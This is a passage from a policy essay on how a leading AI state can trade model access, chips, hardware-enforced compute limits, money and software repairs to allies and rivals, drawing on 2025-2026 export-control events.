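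The United States shut out a close ally whose testers had been making American models safer, and gained a head start of perhaps a few weeks in finding and fixing its own weaknesses. Realists would recognise the motive, but delaying the institute's work is an odd way to protect a lead because that work directly benefits the United States.

### What revocability costs

The June cut-off did Europe little immediate harm. Shamir (2026) points out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and remained available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their public services. An ally that had closed its own AI programme and reorganised its ministries around one American model would have been far more exposed.

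An invented example shows how this affects the price of a deal. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to an ally and its own AI programme is worth 4 a year, or 40 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Each year there is some chance that the leader cuts off access for good, and the ally can't restart a programme it has closed. Instead of closing its programme completely, the ally could keep a small reserve of researchers and chips. The reserve costs 0.5 a year and would let the ally rebuild a programme worth 2 a year after a cut-off.

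| Yearly chance of a permanent cut-off | Value of the deal if the ally closes its programme | Value if it keeps a small reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95 |
| 5% | 69 | 72 |
| 10% | 53 | 59 |
| 20% | 36 | 47 |

With no risk of a cut-off, the ally gains 60 by accepting and might make large concessions in return. At a 10% risk it gains only 13. At 20% it refuses to close the programme, because accepting is worth only 36 and it already has 40. The leader's power to cut off access protects it if the ally leaves, but also makes the payment worth less to the ally, so the leader has to offer more. An ally that keeps a reserve can accept at a higher risk, though the leader then gets a less complete closure than it wanted.

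The leader may also profit from its power to end access without using it. Once the ally has no fallback, the leader can threaten to cut it off unless it lowers a tariff or drops a regulation. The ally might give up almost 10 a year to keep the model. It can foresee this before it signs, which is the commitment problem from the laggard's side.

Washington probably did not mean the June order to put pressure on allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes it as a hasty response to the jailbreak, made with the only tool available. Shamir thinks officials may have wanted to block the model for Americans too. Reiners concludes that Europeans' fears were overblown, because the United States has ways to coerce them that would hurt its own companies less. But an accidental cut-off does as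 much damage as a deliberate one to a hospital or tax office that depends on the model, and good relations with Washington do not protect against it.

### Can the leader promise not to cut access?

Reiners argues that the United States should reassure Europeans by guaranteeing access to its AI technology. When the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his first request was a guarantee of access to chips and models, but he did not get one. France had dropped its objections to Pax Silica after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports, but those assurances did not cover access.

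A full guarantee would remove the protection that made model access attractive to the leader. If the ally shared its account with a rival, or used the model to attack American companies, the leader would have to keep serving it or break its word. The leader would still be better off than if it had handed over the weights, because it could monitor what the ally was doing, but monitoring would be of limited use if it had promised not to cut off access.

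Narrower promises avoid some of this difficulty. Regnier's complaint suggests a promise of equal treatment, under which the United States could withdraw a dangerous model from its allies only if it also withdrew it from comparable users at home. This rule would preserve the emergency power but discourage its abuse, because American companies would lose the model too. It would have allowed the shutdown of 12 June but not the release of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 to American institutions but not to foreign ones.

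G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" in June, which would treat allies differently from everyone else. Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, also asked for partners to take part in the process so that everyone applied similar standards. Reiners says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 meeting. Reiners overlooks the lifting of the export controls on 30 June and the reported reversal on British testing, but is right about guarantees, since the United States has given none in public.

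A time limit on suspensions could also help. The leader might keep the right to suspend access immediately for up to 30 days but need a joint panel's agreement to extend the suspension. The June shutdown would have fallen within that limit. Alternatively, the leader could guarantee access to the previous generation of models and keep full discretion over the newest, which would prevent a sudden collapse of public services without much reducing its lead. Guaranteeing only older models works badly for cyber-defence, where an ally needs a model at least as good as its attackers' models.

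Compensation may be the best compromise. The leader could stop access whenever it liked but would owe the ally a fixed sum unless the ally had broken the agreement. In the example, a payment of 40 would replace the value of the closed programme. With a 20% risk of a cut-off, this would raise the deal's value to the ally from 36 to 61. The leader would have to place the money with a neutral party beforehand, because a government willing to break its promise of access might also refuse to pay.

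Allies could try to protect themselves by making a cut-off costly for American companies. Shamir recommends that Europe build data centres for them to rent. The companies need the capacity. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent computers from its competitor xAI. A reader's comment on Shamir's article raises a strong objection. Lutnick's order applied to foreign employees inside American laboratories, so the government's control came from its legal authority over the company and depended little on where the servers were. Europe could host every server and still lose access. Hosting them would give Europe some bargaining power, because Anthropic would lobby harder against an order that idled the machines it rented, but Europe could not veto the order.

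The same legal authority weakens Carney's advice to have more than one option. An ally that bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June would have depended on one government for both. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Trump administration had asked it to limit the release, and *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. To be safe from American decisions, the ally needs at least one model that American officials can't switch off.

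### The Chinese alternative

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi), publish the weights of their best models. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it even if Beijing objects. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that such models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, with relatively little risk. Leicht also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

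American companies have reached the same conclusion about price and quality. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples, reported in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

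These firms could have bought American models without the political risk a foreign ministry faces, but they still chose Chinese ones. Foreign governments have at least as much reason to choose Chinese models. But the report comes from politicians arguing for restrictions, and a few well-known firms do not show how much of the market Chinese models hold.

A free alternative lowers what the leader can get for access. Suppose the ally in the example can download an open model worth 7 a year. The American model then adds only 3 a year, so even perfectly safe access adds only 30 in total, compared with 60 before. Withholding access also hurts less, since the ally loses 3 a year instead of 10.

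But having an open model as an alternative may make a deal easier to reach. At a 20% yearly risk of a cut-off, the ally in the first example refused to close its programme. With the open model to fall back on, it gains about 11 by accepting. Its own programme also matters less to it, because a free model is already better than what the programme produces. So Chinese open models reduce both the leader's influence over its allies and the amount it must give them to stop building frontier models. This holds only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing good models, and either they or Beijing could stop that.

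How much influence the leader loses depends on the task. Open models are often good enough for translating documents or writing routine software, so an ally would hardly notice a cut-off for these tasks. The leader has much more to offer in cyber-defence. Models have improved so fast in AISI's tests that an ally with last summer's capability might miss flaws that an attacker with this winter's could find. The leader should therefore be able to get the most in return for access to the newest models, and for the same reason it will hesitate most before guaranteeing that access.

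The chairmen's proposal to build up American open models would give allies a back-up that they might trust more than a Chinese one. It would also give the same capability to everyone, including China, and the United States could not attach conditions to it. An ally using open weights would still depend partly on the United States, because the chips needed to run them are mostly American.

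## Can chips be given without giving up control of their use?

An ally with an openly released model still needs machines to run it on, and an ally that wants to train its own model needs many more. A leader can supply this compute by renting out time on machines in its own country, having its companies run data centres in the ally's country, selling new chips, or selling chips that are older or weaker than its own.

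Suppose the United States promises an ally the use of 20,000 advanced chips. If the chips stay in Virginia, the cloud company that runs them knows who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long. The company may not be able to read encrypted data, but it can usually tell a large training run from everyday use, because a training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. It can end the service within minutes, and the ally has no hardware to seize. But if the ally has already trained a model on the chips and copied the weights home, it keeps the model after the company closes its account.

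If an American company instead runs the chips in the ally's country, it can monitor their use just as closely and still shut them down remotely. But the host government controls the building and the power supply and could seize the chips. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russian airlines kept hundreds of leased aircraft that their foreign owners wanted back. Seized chips would keep working, although the ally would lose the supplier's engineers, spare parts and software updates.

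After an outright sale, only the ally knows what the chips are being used for. The United States can refuse to sell it more, but the chips already delivered will run for years. Selling older or weaker chips reduces what the ally can do with each one but gives the United States no more control over their use.

| Form of payment | Who can see the workload | Who can stop it | If the recipient seizes or diverts the hardware |
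|---|---|---|---|
| Time on machines in the leader's country | The operator sees the customer and the amount of use, and sometimes the content | The operator or the leader's government, at once | It has none to seize, but it can resell its access or take home a trained model |
| Data centre abroad run by the leader's firm | The same, though the host may demand to see it too | The operator remotely, or the host by cutting the power | The chips keep working, with no repairs or updates from the supplier |
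| Chips sold outright | Only the owner | Only the owner | The leader can only refuse further sales and support |
| Older or weaker chips | Only the owner | Only the owner | The same, but each lost chip matters less |

### The quotas of January 2025

The most detailed attempt to ration compute by country was the "diffusion rule". The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out three groups of countries:

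| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for companies based there |
| Second | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | About 50,000 advanced chips per country |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Licences normally refused |

The first group included the countries that play the most important roles in the chip supply chain, and so had the most to bargain with. A country in the second group could double its quota to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such an agreement would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American ones. This was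 a very explicit side payment in compute, with 50,000 extra chips offered in exchange for changes in national policy.

The quota covered only part of what a country could receive. A hospital or university could buy up to about 1,700 chips a year without using any of the quota. A trusted local company could obtain up to 320,000 over two years if it met strict security standards. Trusted companies from the first group of countries could place up to a quarter of their total compute in the second group, with at most 7% in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with two million chips could therefore have put 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's quota. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that such companies would not have needed a licence for each project.

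The rule also addressed customers that rent chips to train a model and then keep the model. Buyers in the first group had to certify that they would not rent an outsider enough compute to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Few of these terms took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. A government that had planned to change its export laws in return for a double quota would have lost the offer within four months, though the law did not change to match the policy for another 18 months.

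### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration has preferred to bargain with one country at a time. The week it dropped the diffusion rule, it announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies were to operate the data centres. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American firms. In return, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

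That last condition means both sides gain equally, so the United States has no gap to object to, but equal additions still shrink its proportional lead. If the United States had 75 units and the Emirates 1, adding five to each would cut the American lead from 75:1 to about 13:1. Having Americans operate most of the machines is therefore the more important protection, as long as the host respects that arrangement.

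Actual approvals were much smaller at first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still need Washington's consent for further supplies. The rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes both.

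### Renting chips in a third country

That rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) explained that remote computing through data centres in other countries could get around restrictions on shipping the hardware. Commerce had already clarified in May that its controls covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent computing from a data centre that someone else owned.

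According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. By the diffusion rule's conversion, that is about 760 advanced chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. The requirement also applies if the operator takes on a large Chinese customer after buying the chips. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

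The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce judged these countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters do not need this licence for their own data centres there, although the supplier must report the shipment. The two administrations disagreed about quotas, but both made it easier to put chips abroad under an American operator than to sell them to a local one.

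This policy relies on operators knowing who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, but it does not require anyone to know what a customer is computing. It also seems inconsistent with American policy on direct sales, because the same department had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Strict rules on renting make most sense alongside equally strict rules on selling, because a sale is harder to revoke than a rental.

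### Selling older and weaker chips to China

Nvidia's H20 is a poor chip for training AI models but a strong one for running them. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with earlier American export limits. Its peak arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's, which hampers training. But it moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100, and this often matters more when a finished model is generating text. The United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and let them resume that summer.

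In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. Officials now consider each application for H200-class chips on its merits, where they had previously expected to refuse. The rule limits both arithmetic speed and memory speed, and it sets several conditions:

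- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- China may receive at most half as many chips of each type as American customers have.
- A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out prohibited users, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

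The limit of one half restricts relative gains only loosely. It permits one chip for China for every two in the United States, but the Oxford Martin memo put the American lead in total compute at five to one. Sales at the limit could therefore narrow that lead considerably, though American firms also buy newer chips that China cannot have. The conditions on buyers are weaker still once the chips have arrived. An exporter can certify that a customer has good procedures, but BIS can do little about a broken promise except refuse the next licence.

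Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to records that a House committee released in November (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). That is almost four times the Oxford Martin memo's count of advanced chips in China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. More than 30% of the approved chips were for firms on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some buyers on the list only after they got their licences.

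Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them, though the rule that permits the sales remains in force.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that it keeps China dependent. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and money spent on Nvidia does not pay for research at its Chinese competitor Huawei. Like a state that imports reactor fuel, a dependent rival also has something to lose if relations get worse.

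Opponents answer that China's greatest shortage is of chips. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports a hearing at which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI industry and armed forces. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), issued after a classified briefing, Mast and Crawford said that export controls had strengthened the American advantage. Nobody outside the briefing can check the evidence, and both already wanted tighter controls.

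Much depends on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could supply everything its customers wanted, each Nvidia sale would take business from it. If Chinese factories can't keep up, buyers will take both, and the sales will add to China's compute without slowing its chip industry much. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand far exceeded supply, although some companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

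The dependence argument also holds only if China buys the chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, as one would expect if they knew why Washington wanted to sell it. Dependence on chips is also weaker than dependence on fuel, because a buyer that loses its supplier keeps the chips it has. Large sales to a close rival are therefore hard to defend on these grounds. Small sales of weak chips are easier to defend, but they create less dependence. Too few H200s have been delivered so far to test either side's prediction.

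These sales also achieved little as side payments. The January rule placed substantial requirements on exporters and buyers, but it required no commitment on AI from the Chinese government in return.

### Why a fixed number of chips does not fix power

A leader that fixes the size of a payment still may not control its effect, because algorithmic progress lets the same chips do more each year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which compounds to about 169-fold over two years.

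Suppose an ally receives 1,000 chips, which today can check 10,000 programs a day for security flaws to a given standard. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper and faster hardware, which does not help an ally whose chips stay the same. In the second set of figures, hardware therefore accounts for an assumed factor of 1.4 a year, and better models and software account for the remaining factor of about 9.3.

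| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs checked per day, full 13-fold improvement | 10,000 | 130,000 | 1,690,000 |
| Chips needed for the original 10,000 | 1,000 | 77 | 6 |
| Programs checked per day, without the hardware gain | 10,000 | 93,000 | 862,000 |
| Chips needed for the original 10,000 | 1,000 | 108 | 12 |

To hold the ally to its original capability, the leader would have to take back about 99% of the chips within two years. The rate at which costs fall varies between tasks. In an example from Epoch AI, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The ally needs the newer models to benefit, but it can download many of them.

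The leader's chips improve in the same way, and the leader keeps buying more. If it has a million chips today and doubles its stock every year, the ally's 1,000 chips fall from one thousandth of the leader's compute to one four-thousandth in two years. A fixed number of chips therefore gives the ally growing capability but a shrinking share of compute. The leader can tolerate this if it cares mainly about staying ahead, but not if the danger lies in the ally reaching a particular level of capability, such as being able to break into a power company's network.

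The diffusion rule shows how quickly a quota can go out of date. Perkins Coie noted that in January 2025, 10²⁶ operations was roughly double what developers had used to train the most advanced models. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. A country that pooled its whole quota of 50,000 chips and ran them at 40% of peak speed could do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. So less than two years later, a quota meant to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries would have been large enough to train a model with that many operations.

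### Chips that enforce an agreement

States could limit what the chips will do instead of limiting their number. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip goes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about it and block it. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses on it.

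Suppose a leader gives an ally 20,000 such chips on condition that it trains no model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit could work as follows:

1. The two states agree on the rule, and the guarantee processors install it as a signed software update.
2. During training, each guarantee processor records how much computing its own chip has done.
3. The processors exchange signed records and add up the total for the whole training run.
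4. If the total reaches 10²⁵, which at 40% of peak speed would take about two weeks, they block further training. Otherwise they can certify that the model stayed under the limit, without revealing its design or the exact amount of computing.

If the chips themselves enforced the conditions on their use, an outright sale would be much less risky, because the conditions would apply wherever the chips went. The leader would not need inspectors in the ally's data centre, and the ally could keep its data private. The chips could also check roughly where they were and stop working if somebody moved them to another country.

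The same hardware could give an ally access to a model that can't be withdrawn, without letting the ally copy the weights. The leader would encrypt the weights so that only particular chips in the ally's country could decrypt them. The ally could privately send the model any request, but could not read the weights, retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access". It would protect the ally against a cut-off like that of June 2026 without requiring the leader to release the weights. But the leader could no longer see how the ally used the model or stop bad uses that the safeguards missed.

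Whether the access is irrevocable depends on who controls the chips' security updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. If only the leader could sign those updates, it could end the ally's access by not signing the next one. To prevent this, the permission to run the model would have to remain valid after a missed update, or several states would have to share control of the signatures.

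Shared control could give several states a veto. The chips could block any very large training run that lacked approval from, for example, Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Changes to the rules could likewise require signatures from certain major states or from a large majority of members. This would give a laggard some protection that ordinary promises cannot provide if a leader changed its mind. But a state that can make its own chips could get around the veto by producing them without guarantee processors.

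In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states stay in such an agreement if leaving gives them at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and victory is worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance. These numbers fit together if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. The value of leaving is then 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which almost equals the value of 1 for staying. A leading state that was nearly certain of winning, or that valued dominance very highly, would leave.

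### What exists and what is still a design

Petrie and colleagues describe the technology as it stood in April 2025, when developers had built some of the parts but not the whole.

| Part | State in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Encryption and signed security reports on a single AI chip | In commercial use |
| The same for work spread across many AI chips | Nvidia had suggested it would come in the next generation |
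| Open-source security modules, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra | Available to adapt |
| A guarantee processor that enforces rules on training | Design only |
| An enclosure that could resist a determined state | Design only |
| An international body to check production and keep a register of chips | Proposal only |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. They hoped American export controls would create early demand, because the diffusion rule required strict security for advanced models in data centres outside the United States and its closest allies. The end of that rule removed one of the main commercial reasons to build the technology.

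A rival would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied installing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes several ways to deal with such suspicion. Experts from both sides could design the devices together and justify each choice. Or each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. This duplication might raise the added cost from perhaps 5% to 10%.

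Inspectors could take apart one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker had secretly altered 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker had altered only ten, the chance would be about 1%. An ally would need thousands of altered chips to break a limit on training, but one might be enough to steal a model's weights. The hardware is therefore better suited to limiting training than to protecting a leader's best model in a rival's country.

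Even perfect devices would have other limits. They could govern only the largest systems, since some unregistered chips would always exist. They also could not detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching software for flaws wants to repair or exploit them.

Better methods would also weaken a limit measured in operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would fit within a limit of 10²⁵ in two years. Petrie and colleagues designed the rules to be easy to update, partly to keep up with changing technology. But if several states hold a veto, each of them, including the laggard whose chips would become less useful, must agree to every reduction in the limit.

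## Which payments carry the least military value?

A leader that does not want to hand over chips, models or methods can offer money. Suppose it expects a joint AI project to earn $40 billion a year and wants to give an ally 5% of that. It could pay $2 billion every year or a lump sum of $20 billion, which is equivalent at a discount factor of 0.9. It could also give the ally 5% of the project's shares.

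These payments are worth about the same if everything goes to plan, but an ally that leaves after three years takes $20 billion with it under one and $6 billion under another. Payment in shares falls between these two. The contract could let the project buy the shares back from a departing member, unless it has already sold them.

A yearly share and equity both pay most if the leader's AI succeeds, which is the outcome a state without its own programme has most reason to fear. They also keep the ratio of gains fixed at 19 to 1, however large the project becomes. But as Stafford and Trager identified, a leader may stop making regular payments to a laggard that has fallen too far behind to be a threat.

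The leader's government also has to get the money from companies it doesn't own. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Making the promise costs a company little, but keeping it could conflict with the company's duties to shareholders. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. That requires governments to keep spending on foreigners, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

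### How much of the money reaches the army?

A payment for hospitals can free up money for tanks without anyone breaking a rule. If a government had planned to spend $1 billion on hospitals and the leader pays for them instead, the government has $1 billion to spend on something else. Collier (2006), in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, gives this as the reason to expect development aid to raise military spending. Tian and Lopes da Silva (2020), in *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States*, cite an estimate that recipient governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid.

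The best-known estimate of aid's effect on military spending comes from Collier and Hoeffler's *Unintended Consequences* (2007), which used global data for 1960 to 1999. A simple comparison of countries could mislead, because donors may cut aid to a government that is arming. Collier and Hoeffler therefore used the part of aid that reflects a country's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the largest donors. They assumed that this closeness affects military spending only through aid. They estimated that extra aid worth 1% of a country's GDP raised its military spending by about 3.3%.

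That is 3.3% of the military budget, not of GDP. For a country that spends 3.4% of GDP on its armed forces, the average in their earlier work, it comes to 0.11% of GDP, or 11 cents of each dollar of aid. Williams (2014), in *How foreign aid exacerbates instability around the world*, quotes a matching figure of just over 11% from the paper, along with its estimate that aid pays for 40% of African military spending.

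In *Military Expenditure* (2002), the same two economists, Collier and Hoeffler, had found almost no leakage, an estimated 0.2 cents per dollar with a margin of error of about six cents either way. They attributed this to donors watching military budgets closely. The 2002 estimate, unlike the later one, did not correct for donors' reactions to arming, so the later result depends heavily on whether that correction is sound.

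Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt that closeness to France or the United States affects military spending only through aid. A country close to them may keep a small army because it expects their protection, which would make the 11-cent estimate too low. Closeness could also make weapons easier to buy, which would make the estimate too high.

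Langlotz and Potrafke instead used political changes in donor countries to estimate aid's effect on military spending. Governments divided among more parties tend to spend more, including on aid, and countries that regularly receive aid get most of the increase. Across 124 recipients between 1975 and 2012, they found no general effect after accounting for outliers such as Liberia. Aid did raise military spending in countries that depended on it and were prone to conflict. They also cite Kono and Montinola, who found an effect in autocracies but not in democracies. Tian and Lopes da Silva add that in poor countries, war increases both military spending and the need for aid, which accounts for much of the link between aid and military spending.

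Leakage therefore looks like a problem of poor, unstable or autocratic states. Canada or South Korea would probably not buy many more weapons because of an AI payment, although these studies cover aid recipients and so aren't direct evidence for this. If an ally spent some of the money on defence, the leader might even welcome it. A bigger worry is that the ally could use the money to hire researchers and rent computers for a new AI programme.

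Paying two hostile neighbours is riskier. In Collier and Hoeffler's 2002 model, if both have a reason to raise military spending by 1% of GDP, each also reacts to the other's increase, and spending ends up rising by about 2.5% of GDP. *The Security Challenge in Conflict-Prone Countries* (Collier, Chauvet and Hegre, 2009) proposes that donors cap the military spending of states recovering from civil war. A leading state could attach such a cap to its payments, but an ally that feels threatened by China would be very unlikely to accept one.

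### Hurricane forecasts and other finished applications

The leader could also provide AI that does one useful job. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day's warning of a tropical storm, which is enough time to evacuate a hospital or move fishing boats into harbour.

Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September, DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model that year, and better than the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts. According to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models first forecast in October that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle,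 where the storm came ashore.

Armed forces need weather forecasts too. In June 1944 Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of bad weather, then went ahead when his forecasters predicted a brief improvement. A navy today could use a better storm forecast to save its ships or choose the date of an attack. This advantage is greatest when the enemy lacks the same forecast, but Google DeepMind has released its weather model openly, so both sides can have it.

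Open release also makes the model a poor side payment, because a laggard can download it without signing anything. The leader would have to offer things that aren't free, such as the newest version, computers to run it, or help connecting forecasts to local warning systems. These would be valuable to the Philippines or Bangladesh, but they would not persuade a government to close a serious AI programme. Finished applications are better suited to winning poorer countries' support for safety rules or export controls. Dennis and colleagues suggest encouraging such applications in health, education and farming with prizes or promises to buy a product once someone develops it.

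An application with a narrow purpose can still be harmful. A program that designs medicines might also help design poisons, so the leader has to assess each application separately.

### Repairing software

A leading state can use its best models to find and repair flaws in an ally's software. The repairs make the ally harder to attack and add almost nothing to its ability to attack others. But until a flaw is repaired, knowledge of it is useful to both attackers and defenders.

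Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how long that period can be. The company keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and alter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026:

| Status | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
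| Reported to the software's maintainers, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to them | 193 |

These totals leave out duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic counted 37,966 findings in all, most of which it had not yet listed in the ledger.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, shows that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since 8 September. At that pace, repairing the 4,866 reported flaws would take about 49 years. The true pace is probably faster, because Anthropic updates the ledger of repairs in occasional batches. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's model on their own products, and their repairs never appear in the ledger.

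Anyone with a list of unfixed software flaws knows where to attack, though many entries may be of little use. The maintainer of the data-transfer program curl assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, but a careful spy agency would leave few traces, so the true number may be higher.

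The leading state should give weaker states finished software patches where it can, and show the list of flaws only to the people who need it to write the patches. A patch can still help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then look for users who haven't updated.

Repairs to open-source software also help everyone, including rivals, so they don't reward a state for joining an agreement. Repairs to an ally's own tax system or power grid do reward it, but the ally has to let foreign engineers examine the system. Skilled people are the scarce resource. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000. An ally might gain more from fifty engineers who can check and install repairs than from another thousand reports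 of possible flaws.

### Payments that are not AI

A state that wants its own AI programme for security might give it up in return for a *security guarantee*, another state's promise to defend it. Such a promise transfers no technology and can be cheap. Collier and colleagues describe Britain's ten-year promise to fly troops into Sierra Leone if fighting resumed, which it backed with only eighty soldiers in the country. Peace lasted, though it might have lasted without the promise.

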